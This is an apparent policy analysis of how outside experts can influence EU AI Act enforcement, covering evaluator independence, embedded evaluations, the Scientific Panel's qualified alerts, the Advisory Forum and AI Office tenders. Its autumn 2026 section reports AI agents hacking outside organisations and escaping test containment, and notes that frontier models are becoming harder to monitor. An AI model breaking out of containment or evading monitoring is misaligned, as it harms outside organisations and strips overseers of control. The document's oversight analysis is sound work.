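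During the last round of drafting, the think tank interface proposed exempting a provider only after a four-week search for assessors, and asked the AI Office to increase the supply of assessors through a clear accreditation scheme. The final Code's example of a sufficient search also lasts four weeks. The scoring system could become the basis of an accreditation scheme, though the Office has not promised one.

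Asking evaluators how to score evaluators is awkward because some of the organisations at the July workshop presumably want to test models for providers, and criteria that reward a long track record would favour them over new competitors. They are still the best people to ask what a competent evaluation requires. Their advantage is smaller on independence, where researchers who have studied conflicts of interest in medicine or finance may know more. But such researchers would have struggled to meet the workshop's two selection criteria, which both concerned work on evaluating AI models.

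### What counts as independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has already written a 19-page standard on evaluators' independence, AEF-1, which includes a checklist of possible conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compared the standard with the policies of scientific journals and medical associations and found several gaps. The Code's definition of independence is shorter and has most of the same gaps.

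| The evaluator's tie | Definition in the Code | AEF-1 |
|---|---|---|
| The provider controls it | Not independent | Not independent |
| A staff member left the provider recently | Left to conflict-of-interest policies | No specific question |
| A staff member is discussing a job with the provider | Left to conflict-of-interest policies | No specific question |
| A competitor of the provider owns part of it | Covers only the signatory and its affiliates | The evaluator must disclose the stake |

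Bak-Coleman gives the example of an assessment of Anthropic during which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No", which was accurate but missed the conflict of interest. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, but an evaluator partly owned by a provider's rival could have reasons to judge that provider too harshly.

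Older fields have rules for conflicts of interest. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a paper. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

People who know how to test the most capable models have often worked for the companies that make them, so excluding everyone who did so in the last four years could leave some risks without a qualified evaluator. *PNAS* requires authors to disclose old ties but does not bar them from publishing. Instead of excluding evaluators for recent employment, the Office could lower their score or ask their organisation to assign someone else to the evaluation concerned.

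The prospect of future work is harder to regulate. An evaluator that hopes the provider will invite it back has a reason to be lenient, even if the provider offers it nothing. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this. The AI Office could reduce the pressure somewhat if a good score made evaluators attractive to many providers, since losing one client would then matter less. But some pressure would remain as long as providers choose their own evaluators.

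### Embedded evaluations

These concerns are greater when evaluators spend months inside the company they are assessing. On 27 November 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

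Most outside evaluators have so far tested models through an external interface before release. They learn little this way about risks that depend on how the company uses its own models, such as whether anyone monitors the AI agents that write its code. Deeper access can also make ordinary tests more accurate, so that evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous capability or report one the model does not have.

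The Code requires outsiders to evaluate models but does not expressly require embedded evaluations, and the chairs dropped a broader rule on outside risk assessment in the last round of drafting. The Office's interest in the "state of the art" therefore matters, because it wants experts' opinions on state-of-the-art embedded evaluations and signatories have accepted that they will often have to match the state of the art. If the Office concluded that embedded evaluation is the best available way to assess loss of control, for instance, it could ask signatories why they did not use it. A provider could reasonably reply that the Code's specific rule on external evaluation requires only model evaluations.

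The Office's questions for the workshop cover qualifications, access and transparency. On qualifications, it asks what embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline criteria from July. One difficulty is that confidentiality agreements may prevent an organisation from showing its best work to anyone. The Office also asks whether there should be public tiers of qualification for embedded evaluators, and whether a regulator such as the Office could grade them.

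The Office asks specific questions about evaluators' access. Evaluators might see training data, logs, monitoring systems, incident records and models that the company uses only internally, and the company might have to tell them in advance about new training methods. They could stay continuously, stay for a fixed term or return at intervals. The Office also asks how evaluators could widen the agreed scope if they discover halfway through that the real problem lies outside it, and how to resolve a dispute with the provider about this.

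On transparency, the Office asks what evaluators should be free to publish, including details of any access the provider refused. It also asks on what grounds, and for how long, a provider could redact or delay a report. It suggests that a report might indicate what is missing and whether the omission affects the conclusions. The workshop may also cover cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, two common ways to keep assessors from growing too close to the people they assess.

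### Three proposals the Office cites

The Office refers applicants to three outside texts. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. It welcomes calls by the heads of several leading AI companies for embedded evaluation and sets out conditions that would make such evaluation credible. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation, have other significant business with it, or pay it according to what it finds. The evaluators should keep full editorial control. The ownership condition goes further than AEF-1 because it covers frontier AI companies in general, including competitors of the one being evaluated.

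The signatories also want each company to embed several organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. Readers usually cannot repeat an evaluation that relied on a company's private logs, so a second team with the same access may be the only check on the first.

GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, published the paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* three days later. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies begin assessments now in at least three areas: how they monitor AI agents that work inside the company, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intend. They also recommend that the assessments be continuous, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that there be a clear procedure for escalating serious problems.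 Two of the eight co-authors, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, were among the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the Code, so some of the people who left its details open are also helping to fill them in.

The third text is *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The Office cites it and the Forum's letter to show what a proposal could cover.

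Publication will probably be the hardest of these subjects. A provider could accept quarterly reports and still withhold a damaging finding by calling it a security risk, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the risk was real. A general commitment to transparency does not solve this problem, so applicants could help by proposing who decides on a redaction, how long that person has, and what the evaluator may say in the meantime.

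### Applying for the January workshop

Applicants for the January workshop send a written proposal on how to conduct embedded evaluations. The Office selects participants based on these proposals, then combines the submissions into one document, which participants can comment on before the meeting. In July, the experts responded to a proposal that officials had already worked out. Outsiders therefore have a better chance to influence the starting point in January, although officials decide what goes into the combined document.

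The European AI Office collects applications through an EUSurvey form, where applicants give details about themselves and their experience with risk evaluations and can upload a file. The Office particularly welcomes people who have conducted embedded evaluations, plan to do so soon or have published proposals about them. A proposal may cover only some of the questions and may raise others. The July call closed after nine days, so anyone who wants to take part needs to apply quickly.

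A small research group will probably do best with a short proposal on one neglected question. The Office already has several sets of general principles but fewer detailed answers to questions such as how to give an evaluator credit for confidential work. A group that supplies such an answer is more likely to have it included in the combined document. Participants can also expect disagreement from industry, since the Office plans to draw on model providers' views.

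### Harmonised standards and JTC 21

A harmonised standard could define these terms more firmly than a workshop report. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), write such standards for AI at the Commission's request. They do this in their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21.

Experts normally join through a national standards body rather than by applying to the AI Office. These bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, are the members of CEN and CENELEC. An expert joins a national committee that follows JTC 21, and the national body can then nominate them to one of JTC 21's working groups. Fees vary by country, and some bodies charge nothing. Time is usually the greater burden, because members spend years reviewing drafts and comments. Unlike large companies, university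 groups can seldom make this part of someone's job.

A workshop participant has to persuade a few officials, while an expert in JTC 21 has to persuade a working group, and national bodies then comment and vote on the draft. A good argument from a small laboratory can be dropped during this process, but a point that gets through is much harder to remove.

In 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the AI Act's standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. They were expected to need up to three years, but the work fell behind schedule. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

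That request does not cover the duties of model providers under Articles 53 and 55. The Act allows the Commission to request standards on those duties too, but if it did so in early 2027 and JTC 21 took three years, the standard would be ready only around 2030. The models and the methods for testing them may have changed greatly by then, so a researcher with a better way to evaluate models today has little reason to start with JTC 21.

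A standard would offer a greater legal benefit, however, because following it creates a presumption of compliance, which following the Code does not. It would also replace the Code, so the definitions that the AI Office had developed with evaluators would stay important only if the standard included them. Some of those evaluators would then have to join the slower standard-setting process as well.

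Outsiders also struggle to see how standards bodies reach their decisions. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. She can put pressure on the Commission but cannot force it to act. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that heavy industry involvement in standard-setting could weaken the constraints on AI agents.

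International work on testing may produce usable texts sooner. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public institutes from nine countries and the EU completed its first best-practice guidance in July. Although this guidance is not a harmonised standard, the AI Office could treat a method in it as the minimum it expects from a signatory, because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice.

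## The Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum

The Commission has two standing bodies of outside advisers, the Scientific Panel of independent experts and the Advisory Forum of companies, campaign groups and academics. It appointed both on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Participants in an expert workshop, by contrast, have no further role after its single meeting unless officials invite them back.

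| Feature | Scientific Panel | Advisory Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 68 of the Act and an implementing regulation of March 2025 | Article 67 of the Act |
| Members | 60 experts, who serve in a personal capacity | 174 appointed members and five permanent ones |
| Ties to AI companies | No job or contract with an AI provider | Allowed, since some members represent commercial interests |
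| Subject | Mainly general-purpose AI models and systems | The whole Act, including technical standards |
| Main power | Qualified alerts, which the AI Office must process within two weeks | Advice on request, and a right to be consulted on requests for standards |

Unlike the Scientific Panel and the Advisory Forum, the AI Board represents governments. The European Commission's *Article 65* gives each member state one representative and has the AI Office attend without a vote. The Board also advises the Commission, but outsiders usually have to approach the Board through a national ministry.

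### Choosing the 60 experts

Applications for the panel opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required a doctorate or equivalent experience, a record of influential research, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. These included testing what models can do, protecting their weights from theft, measuring training compute, and risks from a model's own tendencies, such as deceptive behaviour. Applicants sent a letter of up to two pages, a CV and a declaration of interests.

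The selection rules also set national quotas. At least four-fifths of the experts had to be nationals of EU countries or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which belong to the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these 30 countries was to have one to three experts on the panel. The Commission could leave a country out if the country had no qualified applicant, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise.

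Member states pressed for the quotas when they approved the panel's rules, according to *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner, 2025). Kai Zenner advises a member of the European Parliament and worked on the negotiations over the Act. He doubted that a country as small as Malta or Cyprus could always supply a specialist in such a young field, and urged the Commission to use the exception. He wanted panel members who had tested the leading companies' models from outside, including some in their twenties and thirties, because he thought earlier EU expert groups had relied too much on generalists.

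The European Commission filled the quota for all 27 member states, according to its list of members. Among EEA countries, only Liechtenstein has no expert. Eleven of the 60 members come from outside the EEA, one fewer than the rules allow, which partly answers Zenner's objection. They include citizens of Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Egypt. It is harder to tell whether the quotas kept out stronger candidates. Qualified applicants who did not get a seat go on a reserve list, which the Commission uses first when it has to replace a member. A researcher who did not apply in 2025 will probably have to wait for the next call, since the current term runs until mid-2028.

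The panel's members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Under the rules, the panel recommends candidates by majority and the Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair.

### Conflicts of interest

Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. The call states this without exceptions, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, which contains the panel's binding rules, adds the words "which could affect their independence". This gives officials some discretion over minor contracts.

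The ban applies to the expert personally. An expert whose employer tests models for a provider may have no contract with that provider, even though their salary depends partly on the provider's business. The declaration of interests is meant to reveal such ties. Experts must list jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts, advisory board memberships and research funding from the previous five years, including funding that went to their institution. They must also declare substantial shareholdings, patents, positions they have defended in public, and relevant interests of their partner, parents and children. The Commission publishes the declarations of everyone it appoints.

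Declaring an interest does not disqualify an applicant. If officials find a conflict, they can reject the applicant or appoint them with restrictions, such as barring them from certain meetings, drafting work or votes. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run together, must then watch for new conflicts as it assigns work.

Zenner defends letting experts with links to the industry advise its regulator, arguing that the best researchers often have such links, through research grants or contracts to test models. Zenner considers this acceptable if enough members have none and the panel is impartial as a group. The argument is good for decisions the whole panel takes by majority, but less convincing for opinions drafted by a small team, usually a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors. A conflict of interest matters more in a team of three,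 so the secretariat's choice of people for each task may matter more than the overall balance of the panel.

Some panel members have ties to the Office's own work. Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald helped write the Code of Practice as chairs or vice-chairs. If the Office asks the panel whether a commitment in the Code works, they could end up judging their own text. Alessandro Abate, the Office's scientific adviser, is also on the list of members. The ban on jobs and contracts covers neither situation because it applies only to ties with AI providers.

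### How a qualified alert works

The panel can do most by itself through a qualified alert. The European Commission's *Article 90* gives two grounds for one. The panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The procedure has six steps:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They do not need a request from the Office.
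2. They gather evidence. If they need a company's documents, a rapporteur can ask the Office to demand them, provided that at least a third of the panel (20 members) agrees. The Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate.
3. They write the alert, which must give a contact at the provider, the relevant facts and the reasons for concern.
4. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60 must support it.
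5. The panel sends the alert to the Office through a secure interface. The Office has two weeks to process it, but can ask for more information, and the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives.
6. The Office either closes the alert or uses its enforcement powers, after informing the AI Board. It can demand information, evaluate the model or require the provider to act. If it does any of these, three panel members advise the Commission on the case.

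Neither ground requires a breach of the law. A provider that has followed every commitment in the Code may still face an alert if someone discovers that its model gives effective help with a biological weapon. A missing copyright policy breaches Article 53 but would hardly justify an alert, because it does not by itself pose a risk at EU level.

The second ground matters most for models below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains, an alert can lead the Commission to designate such a model as having systemic risk. Better training methods can produce a very capable model with less compute, so the second ground may become the more common reason for an alert.

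The Office has to consider an alert but does not have to act on it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, states that alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 states only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The Office must give reasons when it refuses to demand documents for the panel, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons for closing an alert.

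Members who prepare an alert without a request from the Office work for free, because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks that the Office requested. The regulation lets members start an alert on their own, but only a rapporteur appointed by the Commission can ask for a company's documents. A member whose concern officials do not share may therefore have to rely on public evidence, which makes published research especially useful.

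### Bringing evidence to a panel member

Outsiders cannot issue an alert, and the regulation creates no procedure for them to submit evidence to support one. However, the panel can gather evidence from outsiders at a hearing, which the chair may ask the secretariat to organise if at least three members request it. A researcher who wants a hearing would therefore need to persuade three members to request one, and the chair and the secretariat would then have to agree. The Commission must publish who took part in the hearing and what the panel concluded.

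Researchers can also write directly to a panel member. The Commission publishes the members' names, CVs and declared interests, so researchers can easily find someone with the right expertise. Members must not take instructions from anyone, but the rules do not prevent them from reading unsolicited evidence. An alert can include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

Suppose a laboratory finds that a few hundred dollars of extra training removes the safeguards from a model anyone can download, and that the model then gives expert-level help with growing a dangerous virus. The laboratory should write to a panel member who works on biological risks. That member would have to convince at least 30 colleagues, many of them specialists in other subjects. The laboratory should therefore provide a test that others can repeat, name the exact version of the model and explain why the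 risk concerns the EU as a whole. It may never find out what happened to its evidence, because members must keep what they learn on the panel confidential.

### Ten months without a panel

The Commission had planned to use alerts much earlier, during the year before it could enforce providers' duties. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission believed the AI Office could act on alerts from August 2025 and saw this as a way to encourage companies to adopt the Code.

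But there was no panel until June 2026, ten months after the Commission had meant to start relying on alerts and two months before its full powers began. The copy of the Act in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 90* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the article on alerts applies. A provider could therefore also have disputed the legal basis of any earlier alert, though the question never had to be settled.

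The panel does not appear to have issued an alert since then either. The Commission's accounts of the panel's October and November meetings mention none. This is fairly weak evidence, because the Office could have received an alert without announcing it. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations but does not mention alerts, and it lets officials withhold confidential business information.

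### The panel in autumn 2026

The panel's first real test came after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the incidents as raising the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and discussed losses of control over models, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

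Afterwards the panel contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent the two companies, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether any had affected the EU, and about what the companies had changed in their risk assessments and their safety and security practices.

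The panel helped to prepare questions that companies had to answer, which brought it closer to an enforcement case than any other advisory channel described so far. Its influence on those questions is less certain, because the Commission has not said which ones came from the panel. Any competent official would have asked some of them without the panel's help, such as how many incidents there were and whether they had affected Europe.

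The panel is more likely to have influenced another question, in which the Commission asked the companies about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk noted in November. This question concerns a research finding more than the incidents themselves, and the panel had discussed the same subject on 9 October. However, the Office may have chosen the subject of that meeting and already planned to ask the question.

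No alert was necessary, perhaps because the Office was already examining these incidents by October. An alert makes the Office examine a risk it might otherwise have missed, so the power to issue one will matter more for a problem that has not been in the news.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, in Brussels, with some members online. In the morning, officials reported on their first enforcement actions and told the experts where they needed scientific advice. They also invited members to propose topics for future work. In the afternoon, members discussed what their first projects should cover in five areas:

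- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks (harms that depend on how people and institutions use a model)
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Nearly six months after its appointment, the panel had contributed to an ongoing case but was still defining much of its regular work. This is a good time for researchers to approach members with a method or a neglected question in one of the five areas, before the projects are scoped.

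### Who sits on the Advisory Forum

The Forum's members do not have to be independent of the industry. Article 67 requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests and, among the commercial members, between small companies and larger ones. The Commission opened applications in July 2025 and received more than 700 for the 174 places. Members can serve at most two terms. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) have permanent seats.

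Campaign groups dispute whether the Commission achieved the balance. *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, counts 36 members registered as non-profit organisations, about a fifth of the appointed seats, and argues that too few seats go to groups that promote rights and the public interest. That fifth is still nearly twice civil society's 11% share of participants in the drafting of the Code.

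ECNL's figure does not prove a breach of Article 67, because academics also count as non-commercial members, and a trade association can register as a non-profit while representing companies. Checking for a breach would require classifying all 174 members by whose interests they represent. Anyone can attempt this, using the names listed in the Register of Commission Expert Groups.

The Forum first met on 19 June 2026. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* reports that the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs at its second meeting, on 16 November. Laura Lázaro Cabrera represents the non-commercial members and works on fundamental rights at the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Catarina Santos Nunes represents the commercial members and is chief operating officer of Starkdata,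 a Portuguese company that sells AI-based predictive analytics. Because each side has a co-chair, neither can speak for the Forum alone, but this does not change how many votes each side has.

The AI Office presented topics it may want advice on, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. Companions are chatbots that people use for friendship or emotional support. Agents carry out tasks with little supervision and usually run on general-purpose models, so advice on them could also affect the rules for model providers. Two days later, Lázaro Cabrera and Ó hÉigeartaigh described their advisory bodies to the AI Board. According to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), the Board also decided to elect its own chair for two years at a time.

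### What the Forum can do, and how to reach it

The Forum writes opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission must consult the Forum before requesting a harmonised standard and when drafting common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission writes itself. If the Commission decides to request a standard for providers of general-purpose AI models, Forum members will be able to comment on what it should cover before work on it starts. These members include CEN and CENELEC, the standards bodies that would receive the request.

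People outside the Forum can take part in three ways. The Forum may invite additional experts to its meetings, and it can set up subgroups on particular questions, which may need specialists its members lack. The AI Office may admit observers. An outsider can also give evidence to a member with similar interests, who can raise it in a subgroup. This is the easiest way because it needs only one member's support. For example, a researcher who studies how AI agents fail could offer members a short briefing before the Forum starts writing an opinion on agents.

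The Scientific Panel is the better choice for a technical finding about one model, since it can issue an alert. The Forum is better for evidence about how a rule affects users, small companies or people whose rights are at stake, because its members were chosen partly to represent them.

### Late appointments and control of the agenda

Both bodies started late because the Commission appointed no one until eight and a half months after applications closed. In April 2026, 30 organisations and five individuals complained to the head of the AI Office about the Forum's delay. Their letter, published by Statewatch as *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, says they had asked several times for a timetable but had not received enough information.

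The signatories argued that, without the Forum, discussions about applying the Act took place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. Contributing required contacts and a presence in Brussels, which groups representing the people most affected by AI often lack. They also thought the Forum could have advised on changes to the Act, but it missed that chance by a few weeks because negotiators agreed on the Digital Omnibus in early May.

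The Commission had to choose among several hundred applicants for each body while meeting rules on balance. The size of this task may explain much of the delay, but not why applicants could not get a timetable, which small organisations needed to plan their staff and funding. The Commission did consult outsiders in other ways during those months, and the letter welcomed these consultations.

The Office's control of the agenda is a more lasting problem. The Forum gives opinions only on request, and at its November meeting the Office proposed the subjects. Officials can avoid advice on a sensitive question, such as whether they are enforcing the rules firmly enough, by not requesting it. Members did discuss the Forum's future work at that meeting, and they may raise other subjects in their subgroups. The Forum must also publish an annual report on its activities, where members could list the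 questions on which nobody requested an opinion.

The Scientific Panel has more freedom because it can prepare alerts without being asked, but it too depends on the Office for much of its work. The Office helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure and organises its hearings. Officials would answer that experts with other jobs need this support, and that the Office has to protect the company secrets these experts see. Both points are reasonable, and the panel can still choose some of its own subjects. The topics that members proposed in November will be an early test of this, because the Commission must publish the panel's opinions and readers will be able to see whether any address a question the Office had not raised first.

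## Contracts, commissioned studies and jobs

The AI Office also pays outsiders for expertise. Contractors and employees can influence its work more directly than people who answer a consultation, because officials can use what they produce to assess a particular model. But the Office chooses the questions and may keep the results private. People on its payroll also can't lobby it on the files they handle, so paid work is better suited to people who can offer a method than to those who want to campaign.

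### The €9 million tender on AI safety

In 2025 the Office invited bids for technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose AI models. The notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, links the work to three articles of the AI Act. Article 89 lets the Office monitor compliance, Article 92 lets it evaluate models, and Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability. The Office therefore wanted results it could use in enforcement. The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, funds the work, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*.

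The tender had six lots, each a contract that organisations could bid for separately. The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a forum post by an employee of a procurement consultancy.

| Lot | Budget | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | €1.8 million | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks |
| 2 | €2 million | Cyber offence |
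| 3 | €1.8 million | Loss of control, including deceptive or overly autonomous models |
| 4 | €1.2 million | Harmful manipulation |
| 5 | €1.2 million | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech |
| 6 | €1.08 million | Software for testing models that act as agents |

These add up to €9.08 million, the total The EU AI Act Newsletter also gave. The July 2025 contract notice gave an estimated value of €9.33 million, according to the copy in Licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

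The first four lots match the Code of Practice's list of mandatory risks. The fifth includes discrimination, which is no longer on that list, so the Office is paying for ways to test for a risk that providers may not examine. If the tests showed that the newest models discriminate in ways older ones did not, that would support treating discrimination as a systemic risk.

The contractors for the first five lots have similar tasks. They hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and to set thresholds for the evaluations. They then add existing public tests, build new ones, and write a standard procedure for using them and a template for reporting the results. The Office can also order red teaming or a study of how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. It receives regular briefings on new models, incidents and ways of drawing out more of a model's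 capabilities during a test.

Contractors may have the most influence over the thresholds. A score on a biology test means little until someone decides which scores are alarming, and contractors help the Office decide that before any company's model is in dispute.

### Who could bid and who won

Bids were due by 25 August 2025, about six weeks after the July notice. SamuelK, a consultant, offered rules of thumb for bidders. Organisations with fewer than 15 people should find a partner, those with 15 to 50 might manage alone, and larger ones should be able to bid alone if they were more than three years old. SamuelK also said every bidder needed at least one substantial earlier project. The tender's formal conditions may differ.

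Organisations from some countries outside the EU could bid. Others might still take part as subcontractors if they passed checks on sanctions and exclusion. SamuelK took this point from an AI-generated summary of the tender documents, so a researcher planning to bid on a similar tender should check the original documents.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that it would lead the consortium that won the CBRN lot, with SecureBio working on biological threats and SaferAI on risk modelling. The consortium's subcontractors are GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming on the manipulation lot.

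The consultancy Technopolis Group won the lot on sociotechnical risks. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists its partners as TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The contract runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice.

SamuelK had complained that the EU's AI tenders usually go to the same consultancies, which know the paperwork better than the subject. The CBRN award is a counterexample, since AI safety organisations won it. The sociotechnical award only partly fits the complaint, because the consultancy brought in specialists. For a small research group, joining a consortium as a subcontractor looks like the most realistic way to take part, since a larger partner can handle the administration.

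The sums are small by AI industry standards. If the CBRN contract is worth its full €1.8 million, six organisations share about €600,000 a year for three years.

### Tests that stay private

The contractors do not appear to have published any evaluations or thresholds from this work yet, partly because the tender specifies new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well without having become more capable.

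SecureBio (2026) says it will add established tests, including its own Virology Capabilities Test, to the Commission's assessment framework. It will also develop new tests for biological threats that existing ones miss, and compare models' scores with those of human experts. Researchers can scrutinise an established test that its developers have described publicly, but if a test is private, only the Office, its contractors and perhaps the provider concerned are likely to find any mistakes in it.

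A researcher who builds such a test may get no publication from it, which is a real drawback for someone who needs papers to get the next job. Before joining a bid, researchers may want to ask which parts of the work the team will be allowed to publish, such as the general method or the results for human experts.

A contract with the Office does not seem to stop an organisation from publishing recommendations on a related subject. GovAI works for the Office through the CBRN consortium, and it published its paper on embedded assessments seven months after FAR.AI announced the consortium. Nobody has shown that this work affected GovAI's advice, but readers of a contractor's recommendations should know who its clients are.

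### A study of who is responsible for risk

On 28 October 2026 the EU's Publications Office released the report on the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. The catalogue entry lists only DG CONNECT, the European Commission department that contains the AI Office, as the report's author. The abstract describes a research question and method as an academic study would, so outside researchers may have written the report. If they did, readers cannot check whether those researchers also advise model providers, because the entry does not name them.

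The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which requires signatories to define and assign four responsibilities:

- **Risk oversight:** supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk.
- **Risk ownership:** managing the risks that arise from the company's models.
- **Support and monitoring:** helping the people who manage those risks and checking their work.
- **Risk assurance:** giving the company's leadership an independent view of whether the arrangements are adequate.

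Companies must describe this division of responsibilities in their safety frameworks, which explain how they manage systemic risk. Two further measures require them to give the responsible people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

The report interprets Measure 8.1 using the usual methods of EU law. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related laws, and then the purpose of the rule. It also applies the general principles of proportionality (a duty should not demand more than its purpose requires) and *effet utile* (a rule should have a practical effect).

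These principles can conflict. Suppose a company with 40 employees wants its head of research to own the risks of a new model and also check how well the company manages them. Proportionality favours letting a small company combine roles. *Effet utile* weighs against this combination, because a check means little when people check their own work. A sensible answer might let the company combine other roles but keep the checking role separate.

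The report also compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries. It uses this comparison and the legal analysis to develop priorities for all three measures and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A compliance officer can use the checklist to look for gaps in a company's framework, and an outside researcher could apply it to published frameworks.

The checklist does not bind companies or courts. Its status within the Code is less clear, because signatories have agreed to read the safety chapter in line with AI Office guidance. A report from the Office's own department could look like such guidance, but the Commission did not adopt it as formal guidelines, so a signatory could argue that it is only a study. In practice, following the checklist gives a company a good defence if officials later question its structure, and a company that departs from it should be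 ready to explain why.

### Experts who evaluate a model for the Commission

Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose AI model after consulting the AI Board. It may do so to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a qualified alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf.

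The experts can come from the Scientific Panel or from outside it. All of them must meet the criteria of Article 68(2), which the European Commission (2025) also used to select the panel. They must have scientific or technical expertise in AI, be independent of every provider, and be able to work carefully and objectively. An evaluator whom a provider hires under the Code must be independent only of that provider and its affiliates.

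The Commission chooses the experts, subject to the safeguards in the enforcement regulation of July 2026. A provider can comment on a choice but cannot veto it. Article 92 gives researchers no right to apply for a particular evaluation, so those who want this work can best prepare by making their expertise easy to find and avoiding contracts with providers.

How this procedure fits with the tender is less clear. FAR.AI will provide assessments of frontier models, and the tender notice cites Article 92. A contractor that builds a test for officials to run is plainly giving technical help. If the contractor ran the test itself in a case that could end in a fine, the AI provider might argue that the Commission should have appointed the contractor as an independent expert, with the safeguards that this brings. The Office could avoid the dispute by appointing the contractor's specialists as experts,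 but each would then need to be independent of every AI provider.

### Joining the staff

Employees can have the most lasting influence, because they draft texts and work on cases. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (July 2026) advertised about 40 contract posts for 2027, subject to the budget. Most recruits will join the AI Safety unit or the Regulation and Compliance unit. The posts were for technology specialists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, and applications closed on 8 September.

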